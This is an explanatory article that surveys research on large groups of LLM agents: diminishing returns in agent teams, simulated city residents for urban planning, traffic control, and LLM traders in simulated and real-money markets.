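All of these tasks give agents a score or a clear sign of success along the way, so an agent can tell whether a teammate's idea is an improvement. On Terminal‑Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where feedback is less reliable, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Teams also start slowly: on ARC‑AGI‑3, independent agents were ahead of teams until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens. When the researchers split one agent's budget of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than the single agent.

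Wang, Chen and colleagues found further evidence that giving one agent more time helps less than adding a second agent. On Graph Node Classification, the only task on which they tested this, extending a lone agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, which uses the same total agent time, raised the average by 5.4 points.

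### Why returns fall

How much agents gain from working together depends heavily on the task. As Wang, Chen and colleagues summarise it, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) found effects ranging from large gains to large losses. The clearest gains came on tasks that split neatly into parts that agents can do in parallel. On other tasks, the overhead of working together can outgrow the benefits.

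One drawback of adding agents is that the amount they have to read can grow much faster than the group. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents that all ran on one model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each read everything said before. Two agents take six turns and read 15 earlier messages in total, while eight agents take 24 turns and read 276, about 18 times as many.

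Accuracy tended to rise and then fall as groups grew. In abstract algebra, groups built on Qwen2.5‑72B got 61% right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers padded the conversations with filler to the same length, so longer prompts alone can't explain the drop. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024, and results for eight agents may not hold for a thousand. The study gives good evidence that the amount agents have to read grows fast, but much weaker evidence that any particular group size is best.

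Another drawback is that agents start more work than they merge. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded more than 1.5 million coordination events in groups of 8 to 512 agents, across seven topologies and tasks such as programming and planning. An agent could hand out a subtask, revise or contradict a claim, or merge several claims. The researchers traced each claim back to the claim that started it and called everything with the same origin a cascade.

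As groups grew, agents handed out more work and contradicted each other more, but merging didn't keep up. More and more of the activity in large cascades was duplicated work or unresolved disagreement. Activity also became concentrated. Claims that attracted responses early went on to attract more, and a small share of the agents did much of the work. Cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, up to a cutoff, so very large cascades were rare but not negligible. With an exponent of 2.5, for example, cascades of more than 1,000 events are about a thirtieth as common as cascades of more than 100.

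To test their explanation, Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that prompts a merge whenever a cascade has branched much more than it has merged. Success rates improved, with the largest gains where the imbalance had been worst. This result is better evidence for their explanation than the size of the data set, since many of the 1.5 million events come from the same runs and aren't independent. However, the researchers increased the workload along with the number of agents, which limits what the study can show about adding agents. Some of the growth in cascades could reflect bigger jobs.

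Agents can also pass on mistakes. If ten independent agents each have a 50% chance of being right, at least one almost certainly will be. If all ten adopt the first agent's answer, the chance that any of them is right drops to 50%. Wang, Chen and colleagues saw frequent copying in their teams, whose members agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying is useful when a scorer has confirmed the solution, although it still leaves fewer agents exploring alternatives. Without a scorer, it can also spread errors.

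The 50-agent Minecraft test that produced a "sole fertilizer operator" is an anecdote about coordination overhead. It can't show that 50 agents were too many, because there was no comparison with, say, five agents in the same world. Tom's Hardware reports that zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and that the survivors grew cautious, abandoned many of their ambitious plans and drifted into bureaucracy. The zombies may have hurt the group as much as the bureaucracy did.

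A manager doesn't necessarily solve these problems. When Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator on three tasks, the teams did worse than both the leaderless teams and the independent agents, because workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share findings only through it. Anthropic tried three ways of organising swarms that spent 12 hours building computer games. It told some agents only to form teams, prescribed the types of team for others, and put others under a "CEO" agent. The games were bad in all three cases, and the form of organisation made little difference.

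### Can speed become capability?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that swarms of agents mostly make work faster. He compares different rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the input raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Returns can be even worse, with each tenfold increase in agents bringing a smaller improvement than the last. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic or worse returns when the goal is to solve harder problems and not just to finish sooner.

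Naam is arguing against the idea that huge numbers of AI researchers could set off runaway improvement in AI. Models of that process often assume much better returns than swarms have achieved. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which amounts to λ = 1. Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which would put λ at about 1.4. With Ord's range, doubling the agents gives only 1.4 to 1.6 times the work. Naam also points to OpenAI's own research, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, although that count doesn't show whether the experiments got better.

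But speed can turn into capability when the result of one job improves the next. Understanding AI gives the example of a swarm that runs experiments on how to train better models, so that the next model is smarter even though the agents in the swarm are not. AI research also involves long tasks, and agents can often check their results along the way. Park, Kontonis and colleagues found that communication helped most under these conditions. λ may also rise as companies train models to work together.

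Small teams reached better results at equal cost in the packing problem and on LP85, so Naam's position is too strong if it means that teams never do. But those teams had three to five members. The experiments with larger groups show no sign that the advantage keeps growing, and Wang, Chen and colleagues found that splitting 100 agents into small teams worked better. There is hardly any evidence on groups of thousands. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the company hasn't tested this because such runs are so expensive.

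Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times faster soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup. Ord estimates that working three times as fast would take roughly 5 to 9 times as many agents, and working 100 times as fast would take 720 to 10,000 times as many. Even then, the agents would have to wait for each experiment to finish.

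## What do large agent populations do in urban planning?

A simulated city needs enough agents to represent its residents, whereas a swarm needs only as many as its task can use. Planners want to know how people will respond to a new bus line or a storm warning before they spend money or risk lives, and simulated residents let them estimate this cheaply. Nearly all the evidence on planning comes from these simulations. In the minute-to-minute running of cities, software already controls traffic signals and drives taxis on real streets, but the systems of this kind described below are not LLM agents.

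### A day in a simulated life

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each simulated resident has a profile of fixed facts, such as age, education and personality, and a changing status that covers mood, money, relationships and needs. The needs follow the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which hunger and tiredness come before safety, and safety before company. A language model plans how to meet the resident's most pressing need and turns the plan into a series of actions.

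One of the residents is an office worker. At 8:00 its main need is safety, which in this scheme includes work, so the agent commutes to the office, answers urgent emails and attends a planning meeting. At 12:30 hunger becomes the main need, and the agent compares prices at a grocery store and makes lunch. At 13:30 it messages a friend to meet a need for company. It then works until 18:00, goes home, cooks dinner, plays video games and gets ready for bed at 22:00. The schedule is plausible, but the agent's thoughts are less so, such as its reflection over lunch that "Economic constraints necessitate adaptive consumption patterns".

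The language model doesn't decide everything. When the agent wants to go out, the model chooses a type of place, such as a café, and how far to travel. A formula from geography, the gravity model, then gives the probability of choosing each café j:

P_j = (S_j / D_j^k) / Σ_m (S_m / D_m^k)

S is a café's attractiveness, D is its distance, and k sets how strongly distance puts people off. The sum covers all the cafés within range. If k is 2, the agent is four times as likely to choose a café 500 metres away as an equally attractive one a kilometre away. A traffic simulator then moves the agent through a map of real roads by car, bus or taxi, or on foot.

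Each resident also has relatives, friends and colleagues, and every relationship has a strength from 0 to 100. Residents write more often to people they are close to. The model drafts each message based on the sender's mood, needs and past conversations, and the message can change the recipient's mood or plans.

Piao and colleagues report 5 million interactions among more than 10,000 residents and their surroundings. Each resident averages about 492 interactions a day, of which 466 are requests for information from the city map and only nine are messages. This mix may suit a study of traffic, but it offers fewer chances for behaviour to emerge from conversation.

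### Running thousands of residents

The simulation puts residents into groups that share network connections, because a large population would use up the computer's connections if every resident ran as a separate program. Residents don't take turns, so one can wait for an answer from the language model while the others carry on.

*A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 30,000 residents in AgentSociety on 24 graphics chips. Each chip held its own copy of Qwen2.5‑7B, a small model, and these copies made all the residents' decisions. Each resident needed about one model call per round. A round covered five minutes of city time and took 252 seconds at best, so a full simulated day would take about 20 hours. With 10,000 residents, it would take six and a half hours.

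Zhang and colleagues also compared simulated movements with records from 169 people in Beijing. The mismatch score for how widely people ranged was 0.023 for agents using the real map and 0.427 when a language model made up the destinations and distances. Act2Loc, a conventional program for generating movements, scored 0.024, so the realism of the agents' movements seems to come largely from the map. The agents outperformed Act2Loc more clearly in matching the number of things people set out to do in a day, with a mismatch of 0.073 against 0.131.

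### A hurricane and six green campaigns

Piao and colleagues tested whether AgentSociety could reproduce people's response to Hurricane Dorian in 2019. They simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, over nine days and gave them weather updates. Before the storm, 70–90% of residents travelled. The share fell to about 30% during the phase the researchers labelled "landfall", and then recovered.

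The researchers compared the simulated trips with data on real trips collected by the company SafeGraph. In both, the number of trips dropped around 30 August and recovered in early September, with some differences at the peak of the storm. Piao and colleagues describe the trends as similar but give no figure for the error. They also rescaled the daily totals, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated residents made the right number of trips.

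The "landfall" phase ran from 31 August to 2 September, the Labor Day weekend. Dorian reached the Bahamas during those days but didn't pass the South Carolina coast until 5 September, so some of the drop in real trips may reflect the holiday. A simple rule that keeps most people at home during a hurricane might have produced a similar curve, but the experiment didn't test one.

In the urban-sustainability experiment, six research teams tried to persuade 200 simulated residents of Beijing to travel in greener ways. Each team had a budget of 100,000, from which a poster cost 1,000 and a city-wide announcement 10,000. Conversations with individual residents were free but limited in number. The next day, the residents answered a ten-question survey, and the researchers recorded how they travelled. There was no data from real people to compare the results with.

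All six campaigns improved the survey answers and reduced estimated carbon emissions from travel, compared with a simulated baseline. The best campaign relied heavily on appeals to personal moral duty, which Piao and colleagues say agrees with earlier research on people. But Park and colleagues suspected that the agents in their town were too cooperative, and simulated drivers may also be more willing than real ones to give up their cars after seeing a poster. Six campaigns are also too few to establish which kind of message works best.

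### New York from 400 answers

AgentSociety queries the language model separately for each resident, which becomes too expensive for a city of millions. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) instead queries the model for archetypes, each representing many similar people. The paper adds this method to a simulation framework, AgentTorch, and uses it to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID‑19 pandemic.

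The program first groups residents by characteristics such as age, gender, income and area. It then tells the model about one group's circumstances, including local case numbers and any stimulus payment, and asks whether such a person would go to work. The model answers yes or no. After M answers, the program estimates the probability of working as

p = (number of yes answers) / M

and makes a separate random draw for each resident in the group. People in the same group can therefore act differently, though only by chance. In the main test M was 3, so the estimate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

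For each weekly decision, the simulation needed about 400 calls to GPT‑3.5, or one for every 21,000 residents. Chopra and colleagues compared the results with official data on how many people were working or looking for work. The simulated changes correlated positively with the real ones in three of New York's five boroughs, but not in the other two.

They also compared archetypes with two alternatives. One was a conventional model of all 8.4 million residents with hand-written rules. The other used the language model to simulate 300 individuals and scaled up the results to the whole city. The researchers fitted all three to past data and then measured the average squared error of their forecasts:

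| Method | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypes for 8.4 million people | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules for 8.4 million people | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300 individually simulated people | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The hand-written rules beat the 300 individual LLM agents, so in this case covering the whole population mattered more than having a language model decide for each person. But the test covers one city in one crisis, and the model's training data may have included accounts of that crisis. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge the training data problem, which could make forecasts more accurate for this past crisis than for a future one.

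Archetypes would be harder to use for a neighbourhood plan. Whether someone supports a new junction may depend on the street they live in, whether they own a car and whether they use a wheelchair. Each additional yes-or-no characteristic can double the number of archetypes, so adding ten could multiply the number by 1,024.

### A billion agents without a language model

Another way to reduce calls to the language model is to train a surrogate, a small model that imitates its decisions. Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used one in Light Society, the simulator described in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. They drew the agents' characteristics from 10,000 profiles in the World Values Survey, so each profile is shared by 100,000 agents on average.

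Each of the billion agents agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected fifth are influencers, and in each round 1% of them try to sway their direct contacts. A small neural network, trained on the language model's responses to such encounters, determines whether the contact's opinion changes. It replaced most calls to the language model in the main experiment and all of them in repeat runs of the billion-agent simulation.

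To test the surrogate, Guan and colleagues ran simulations of 10,000 agents in which the surrogate made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decisions. The agents' opinions changed in similar ways each time. This is evidence that the surrogate imitates the language model well, but not that either one imitates people.

The five repeat runs with a billion agents gave almost identical results, varying by at most 0.006% of their average. Random choices would be about as consistent at this scale. If a billion people independently picked one of three opinions at random, the number choosing each would typically vary by about 0.0045%. A large population averages out random differences between agents, but not errors that the agents share.

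One such error could come from the language model's existing bias towards certain opinions. When half the influencers disagreed with the unemployment statement and the rest were neutral, the population drifted towards neutral instead of disagreement. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the agents' existing tendency to agree with the statement. A planner's simulated debate about bus lanes might similarly reflect the model's bias on that subject, however many simulated residents took part.

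Surrogates also generally need new decisions from LLM agents and more training when the language model, prompt, population or topic changes. *APS* (2026) tested an adapted version of Light Society's surrogate on 10 million agents. Training that surrogate required 8 million decisions from a completed simulation of a million LLM agents.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a much smaller surrogate, an economic agent with 12 adjustable numbers fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand decisions made by a language model. A laptop can simulate large societies of such agents. But each agent only decides how much to work and spend, based on a handful of numbers such as the interest rate, so it couldn't respond to a written plan for a park.

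As these simulations grow, the language model makes fewer of the individual decisions:

| Simulation | Simulated people | What makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSociety, Zhang and colleagues | 30,000 | One language model, with about one call per person per round |
| AgentTorch, Chopra and colleagues | 8.4 million | One language model, with about 400 calls per weekly decision |
| Light Society repeat runs, Guan and colleagues | 1 billion | A small surrogate and no language model |

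### Growing a city

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets a city grow, whereas these simulations fill a fixed setting with people. Up to 200 households move in during the first three simulated years. GPT‑4o mini decides what they buy, where they live, and whether they accept a job. It also makes decisions for firms, the government and the central bank.

Households can invest in a shared fund. When the fund has enough money, a version of GPT‑4 that can read images uses a map of the city to decide whether to start a new firm, which of 44 types it should be, and where to put it. Homes ended up near the centre and production buildings around the edge, although the researchers hadn't asked for this arrangement.

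This layout is a weak example of emergence. In Schelling's model of segregation, people formed segregated blocks by responding only to their own neighbourhoods. In SimCity, a single model uses the map to place every firm, so the layout may reflect that model's assumptions about what a city looks like. A better test of emergence would be to replace the model, or to let each firm choose its own site using only local information.

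Feng and colleagues found that their simulated economy reproduced several known patterns, such as richer households spending a smaller share of their income on food. They didn't report a similar check of the city's layout. They also note that they haven't calibrated the simulation with real data and that it doesn't predict real outcomes.

### Simulated participation

In participatory planning, residents help shape a plan before the authorities approve it. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) simulated this process for two areas of Beijing. One agent acted as the planner and drafted a land-use plan. Agents playing residents with different backgrounds then discussed the plan, and the planner revised it in response. To reduce the number of model calls, only some residents spoke in each round while the others listened.

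Zhou and colleagues judged the plans on four measures: access to facilities ("service"), access to green space ("ecology"), how well a plan met residents' particular needs ("satisfaction"), and how well it met those of vulnerable groups ("inclusion"). The agents' plans beat those of human experts on service and ecology, and beat all the other methods tested on satisfaction and inclusion.

The planner was given the simulated residents' wishes before it revised its plan, which makes the last two results less surprising. No real residents assessed the revised plan. The four measures also omit much of what makes planning difficult, including cost, land ownership and whether existing residents would have to move.

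Later work tries to find out how a plan would work in practice. In *Planning, Living and Judging*, Ni, Wang and Liu (2024) proposed a cycle in which agents draft a plan, simulate living with it, and evaluate the result before revising it. This could reveal problems that residents wouldn't think of during a discussion, such as a clinic that is hard to reach after work. But if the same language model drafts the plan, plays the residents and judges the outcome, it can miss the same problems in every round.

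There is some direct evidence that simulated residents represent public opinion poorly. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which language models voted on urban projects and struggled to represent diverse and unbiased views. Adding more simulated residents wouldn't solve this if they all came from the same model.

### Traffic signals

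In research on traffic signal control, a separate agent often controls each junction and learns by trial and error in a simulator. The agent has only seconds to choose which road gets a green light, whereas a planner may have months to compare two road layouts.

*Toward A Thousand Lights* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to 2,510 signals in a simulated Manhattan. The agents learned to reduce "pressure", the difference between the number of vehicles approaching a junction and the number on the roads leading out of it. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north onto a road already filled by 10 cars, and 8 are waiting to go east onto a road with only one. The pressure is 2 northbound and 7 eastbound, so the eastbound cars should get the green light. A signal that works this way avoids sending cars into a full road, which helps the next junction even if the two never exchange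 messages.

Learning to control traffic signals is harder for many agents than for one. When the agent at one junction changes its behaviour, it also changes the traffic reaching neighbouring junctions, so each agent has to adapt to others that are still learning. Researchers train these agents in simulators first because mistakes on real streets would cause delays or accidents.

Some cities already use traffic signals that coordinate with each other. Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, began operating at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. Each junction schedules its own green lights and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect. The developers reported that travel times fell by about a quarter. Surtrac's signals are cooperating agents, but they use scheduling calculations rather than a language model.

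### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic signals. The driverless taxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

In some cases, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in during the power cut that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the street and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

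Each request was a reasonable precaution. The cars didn't need to communicate with one another for the system to fail, because they ran the same software, met the same problem at about the same time and relied on the same group of people. Suppose that group can answer 20 requests a minute. It can keep up with 15, but if 40 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another half an hour for an answer.

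Waymo's cars aren't LLM agents, but the episode is good evidence about correlated behaviour because it happened on real streets. Testing one car at one dark signal wouldn't have revealed the problem. After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars information about outages so that they could proceed with less help. Simulated populations can run into similar limits. When Zhang and colleagues split their 30,000 residents into 16 groups instead of eight, too many requests to the language model failed and the run collapsed.

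### What planning authorities use

Large populations of LLM residents are still almost entirely a research tool. Piao and colleagues propose that policymakers use AgentSociety to test their ideas, but researchers designed and ran the experiments described above. There is little public evidence that any planning authority has approved or rejected a project because of how LLM residents responded to it.

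Transport authorities have long used models that give each simulated resident a home, a job and a daily schedule. San Francisco's county transportation authority has had one since the early 2000s. These models use statistical rules based on travel surveys, so planners can see which data a forecast depends on. An LLM simulation would have to forecast better than these models to justify its extra cost, and the near-tie with Act2Loc in Beijing suggests that this won't be easy for ordinary travel.

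Authorities do use language models for other planning work. In 2025 the British government introduced Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents and maps into digital data. It has also tested Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations by theme. Both tools process material from real people and institutions, so officials can check the output against the originals.

### Cheap tests and real consultation

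Simulated residents let planners try many options at low cost. AgentSociety can run six green-travel campaigns on the same simulated people, each as if the other five had never happened, which a city can't do with real residents. Planners could also test an evacuation without endangering anyone. Even an unreliable simulation can be useful if it reveals something that people can check, such as a school that many children can't reach by bus.

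But the low cost could tempt a council to replace real consultation with simulation. Residents know things that no profile contains, such as which path floods after rain. They can also reject all the options, suggest a new one or challenge the decision in court. A simulated resident doesn't have to live with the result, so its approval gives a plan no democratic legitimacy, even if it correctly predicts what real residents think.

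Simulated debates could also favour some groups over others. In Light Society, agents with more education were better at persuading others and harder to persuade, and agents with both high incomes and postgraduate degrees were the most persuasive. If planners used a similar simulation to settle a housing dispute, poorer and less educated residents could lose influence before anyone consulted them.

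A safer use is to run the simulation before a real consultation and publish its predictions. Planners could use it to discard options with obvious faults and to prepare questions, while residents could still raise other issues. The council could then compare the predictions with what residents said. If the simulation predicted mostly concerns about parking, but residents were mostly worried about ambulance access, planners would learn that access was a concern on that street and that the simulation had underestimated it.

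## What do agent populations do in finance?

Finance gives researchers a quick way to check what groups of LLM agents do, because a trader sees a new price within seconds, whereas a city planner may wait years to learn whether simulated residents were right about a bus line. Agents work in three financial settings. Inside one firm, a small team of agents can research shares and choose trades. In a simulated market, LLM agents trade with one another using pretend money. In live markets, systems owned by rival firms and private investors trade with one another using real money, and they have no common designer.

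### Teams inside one firm

A trading team is a small swarm, usually with an orchestrator. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes FinCon, in which analyst agents work under a manager agent to make portfolio decisions. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) covers FinArena, which combines share prices, news and company accounts. Trading teams divide the work much as Anthropic's research teams do, but they produce a decision to buy or sell instead of a report.

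Like other groups of agents, these teams can pass on mistakes. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked four AI systems, each working alone rather than in a team, for stock recommendations using three styles of prompt. They found recurring reasoning failures, including financial misconceptions, outdated information and errors carried over from one step to another.

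Developers often test teams of trading agents on past prices, which can overstate the teams' performance if the model's training text covers the same period. Even a reliable test would provide little evidence about large populations, because each team has only a few members and its trades are usually too small to change prices.

### One round of a simulated market

In a simulated market the agents' own orders set the price. Lopez-Lira built one in which a share pays an average dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earns 5% interest a round. The share's fundamental value is the amount of cash that would earn as much in interest:

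$1.40 / 0.05 = $28

At the start of a round, each agent gets a prompt with its role, cash and shares, recent prices, and information about dividends. The prompt also includes the order book, a list of offers that no one has accepted yet. The agent estimates what the share is worth, predicts the next price and places its orders. A limit order sets the worst price the agent will accept, while a market order trades at the best price available.

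In Lopez-Lira's sample round, the last price was $29. The highest bid was $28, and these were the cheapest shares on offer:

| Shares for sale | Price |
|---|---|
| 4,400 | $29.00 |
| 1,000 | $29.50 |
| 2,000 | $30.00 |

One agent, whose role was to profit from market inefficiencies, valued the share at $28 and expected the price to stay at $29. It offered to sell 1,000 of its shares at $29.50, behind the 1,000 already on offer at that price.

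Suppose a second agent reads good news about the company, decides the share is worth $31 and sends a market order for 5,000 shares. The program first gives it the 4,400 shares at $29.00, then 600 of those at $29.50. The agent pays $145,300, or $29.06 a share on average, and the last price is now $29.50. The first agent has sold nothing, because 400 shares offered earlier are still ahead of its own in the queue.

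In the next round, every agent sees the new price. An agent that follows trends may buy because the price rose, which would push the price up again. Agents can therefore influence one another without exchanging messages. Real exchanges match orders continuously, but Lopez-Lira used rounds because language models respond too slowly for continuous matching.

### Eight traders and a $28 share

Lopez-Lira's main experiments used eight GPT‑4o agents: two ordinary investors, two optimists, two speculators and two market makers, which offer to both buy and sell. He started one market at $14, half the fundamental value of $28, and another at $56, double that value, and ran each for 15 rounds. The price in the first market rose towards $28, but in the second it stayed far too high.

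The mix of agents may explain part of this difference, since it included two optimists and no pessimists. The rules also banned short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), so an agent that thought the price was too high could sell only the shares it owned. By November 2025, Lopez-Lira had added simulations of aggressive short selling and of manipulation through social messages.

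The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. The behaviour of such a market therefore depends heavily on the roles its designer assigns, and a bubble among agents assigned to be optimists only partly shows how language models behave. The experiment gives good evidence that GPT‑4o can follow a trading strategy, but eight agents and a few runs can't establish how larger markets behave.

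### A thousand investors in Shanghai

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to simulate real people by basing its traders on 639 users of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu and their habits, such as selling winners early and holding on to losers. In the main experiments, 100 traders running on GPT‑4o traded ten indexes built from 50 large Shanghai stocks. The simulation covered 15 June to 15 November 2023 and gave the traders news and company announcements from that year.

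Each trader updates its beliefs about the market, searches for information, and then decides whether to trade or to post on a forum. The forum mainly shows traders the posts of others who trade as they do. The program measures the similarity of traders u and v as

S(u, v) = Σ_i min(w(u,i), w(v,i)) / Σ_i max(w(u,i), w(v,i)),

where w(u,i) is how much u has traded in industry i, with recent trades counting for more. If one trader has a weight of 3 in technology and 1 in property, and another has 1 in each, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

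Yang and colleagues reported several patterns known from real markets. Very large price changes were more common than a bell curve would predict, turbulent days tended to follow turbulent days, and trading volume rose with returns. They also reported a "leverage effect", which usually means that prices swing more after a fall, but their evidence was a weak tendency for falls to follow earlier falls.

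These patterns are weak evidence that the traders behave like people. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that older simulations with simple rules also produce extreme price changes and clusters of turbulent days. Some of the turbulence may come from the real news, which also arrives in clusters. Running the same traders on the same news without the forum would help show what their interaction adds. The traders also split into groups with similar habits, but the forum encourages this by showing them posts from similar traders.

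In one run, Yang and colleagues raised the number of traders to 1,000 and found a correlation of 0.77 between the simulated index and the real one. They also reported a "maximum cross-correlation" of 0.9998 with no time lag, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. They may not have subtracted each series' average first, in which case any two series that stay near the same level would score close to 1.

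Even a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that the traders could predict a market. Two indexes that both drift downwards for five months will correlate even if their daily movements are unrelated. The traders also read the real news, and GPT‑4o came out in 2024, so its training text may have covered the period.

In another test, the researchers replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent them to the best-connected traders. Sell orders rose from 50 for every 100 buy orders under normal news to about 100, and prices fell sharply. Yang and colleagues call this panic selling, although sell orders only roughly matched buy orders. The program ends a run early if prices move beyond set limits or too many traders drop out, so the simulation isn't suited to measuring how bad a crash could get.

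Like AgentSociety, TwinMarket queries the language model separately for each simulated person. Wang, Cao and Wei (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Utilities*, use fewer queries by having the model interpret the news once for each type of investor. A formula then turns that interpretation into separate decisions for each investor. In a simulated Chinese stock market, this method reproduced persistent turbulence and lasting differences in wealth. It resembles the use of archetypes in the New York simulation and has a similar drawback. If the model misreads a story, every investor of that type starts from the same mistake.

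### Do LLM traders blow bubbles?

In a bubble, traders push an asset's price far above its fundamental value before the price crashes. Economists have produced bubbles in experiments with human volunteers for decades, even when everyone had the information needed to work out that value. Bubbles are therefore a useful test of whether LLM traders can stand in for people.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on six models and compares the results with those from 19 markets of human traders. In each LLM market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 periods. The share was worth 14 units throughout, and the organisers bought it back for 14 at the end. The table gives the typical distance between the market price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared error the paper reports.

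| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| People, average price | 20.7 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT‑3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| Grok‑2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| GPT‑4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |

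Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use LLM traders to imitate human markets, because the large bubbles seen in human markets didn't appear reliably. The LLM traders' strategies also varied less than people's. But the models differed greatly from one another, and the team judged three of the six closer to human behaviour than to textbook rationality. When the team mixed all six models in markets of 24 agents, one market in three produced a bubble, with a lower peak than in the human markets.

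Newer models don't settle the matter. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a simpler market, with six agents and 50 periods. The agents only forecast prices, and earned more the closer they came. A formula set each price from their forecasts for the next period:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the fundamental value. If every agent forecasts 200, the price is 193. High forecasts therefore nearly come true, but the price keeps climbing only if the agents keep raising their forecasts.

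Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of six human groups had produced one in an earlier experiment. Four of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3‑14B, produced one every time, and Qwen3‑32B did so in 40% of runs. The other ten never did, and three of them, including GPT‑5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60.

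Greater ability can make bubbles either more or less likely. Qwen3‑14B stopped producing them when the researchers switched off its reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model needs some skill to project a trend into the future, while a more capable model works out the fundamental value and forecasts that.

Even when models produced bubbles, these didn't closely match human ones. Human bubbles took about 16 periods to peak and three to lose half their height. With Qwen3‑14B, prices peaked after about seven periods and took nearly nine to halve. Henning and colleagues' warning about using LLM traders in place of people therefore still holds, but the claim that LLM traders rarely form bubbles depends on the model.

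### Who else is in the market

Saxena and colleagues also put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Bubbles formed in 52% of runs, sometimes after a long calm period, although only two of the six models had produced bubbles in single-model markets.

This is a stronger case of emergence than the patterns in TwinMarket. The agents were not instructed to create a bubble, and four of the models never produced one in groups made up only of their own copies. Training partly explains the result, because two of the models tend to follow trends on their own. But the others changed their forecasts in response to prices that those two helped create.

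A further experiment put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3‑14B agents. Gemini began by forecasting 60, then started to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a period, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent, and it made the price swings larger. In the same position, GPT‑5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points and made the swings smaller. An agent can therefore do well for its owner while making the market less stable.

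LLM traders look much more stabilising when the other traders act at random. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for 100 rounds, during which the fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the value more closely as they replaced random traders with LLM agents. With only LLM agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

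Random traders are an easy standard to beat, and the agents could see an estimate of the fair value. The benefit also disappeared when all the agents read the same false commentary about that estimate. All of these are laboratory results.

### Contests with real money

Since 2025, several public contests have let language models trade with real money. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Nobody intervenes in the trading, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

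In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena, in October and early November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid* reports that the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, made a profit. The four American models lost money, and GPT‑5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half their funds.

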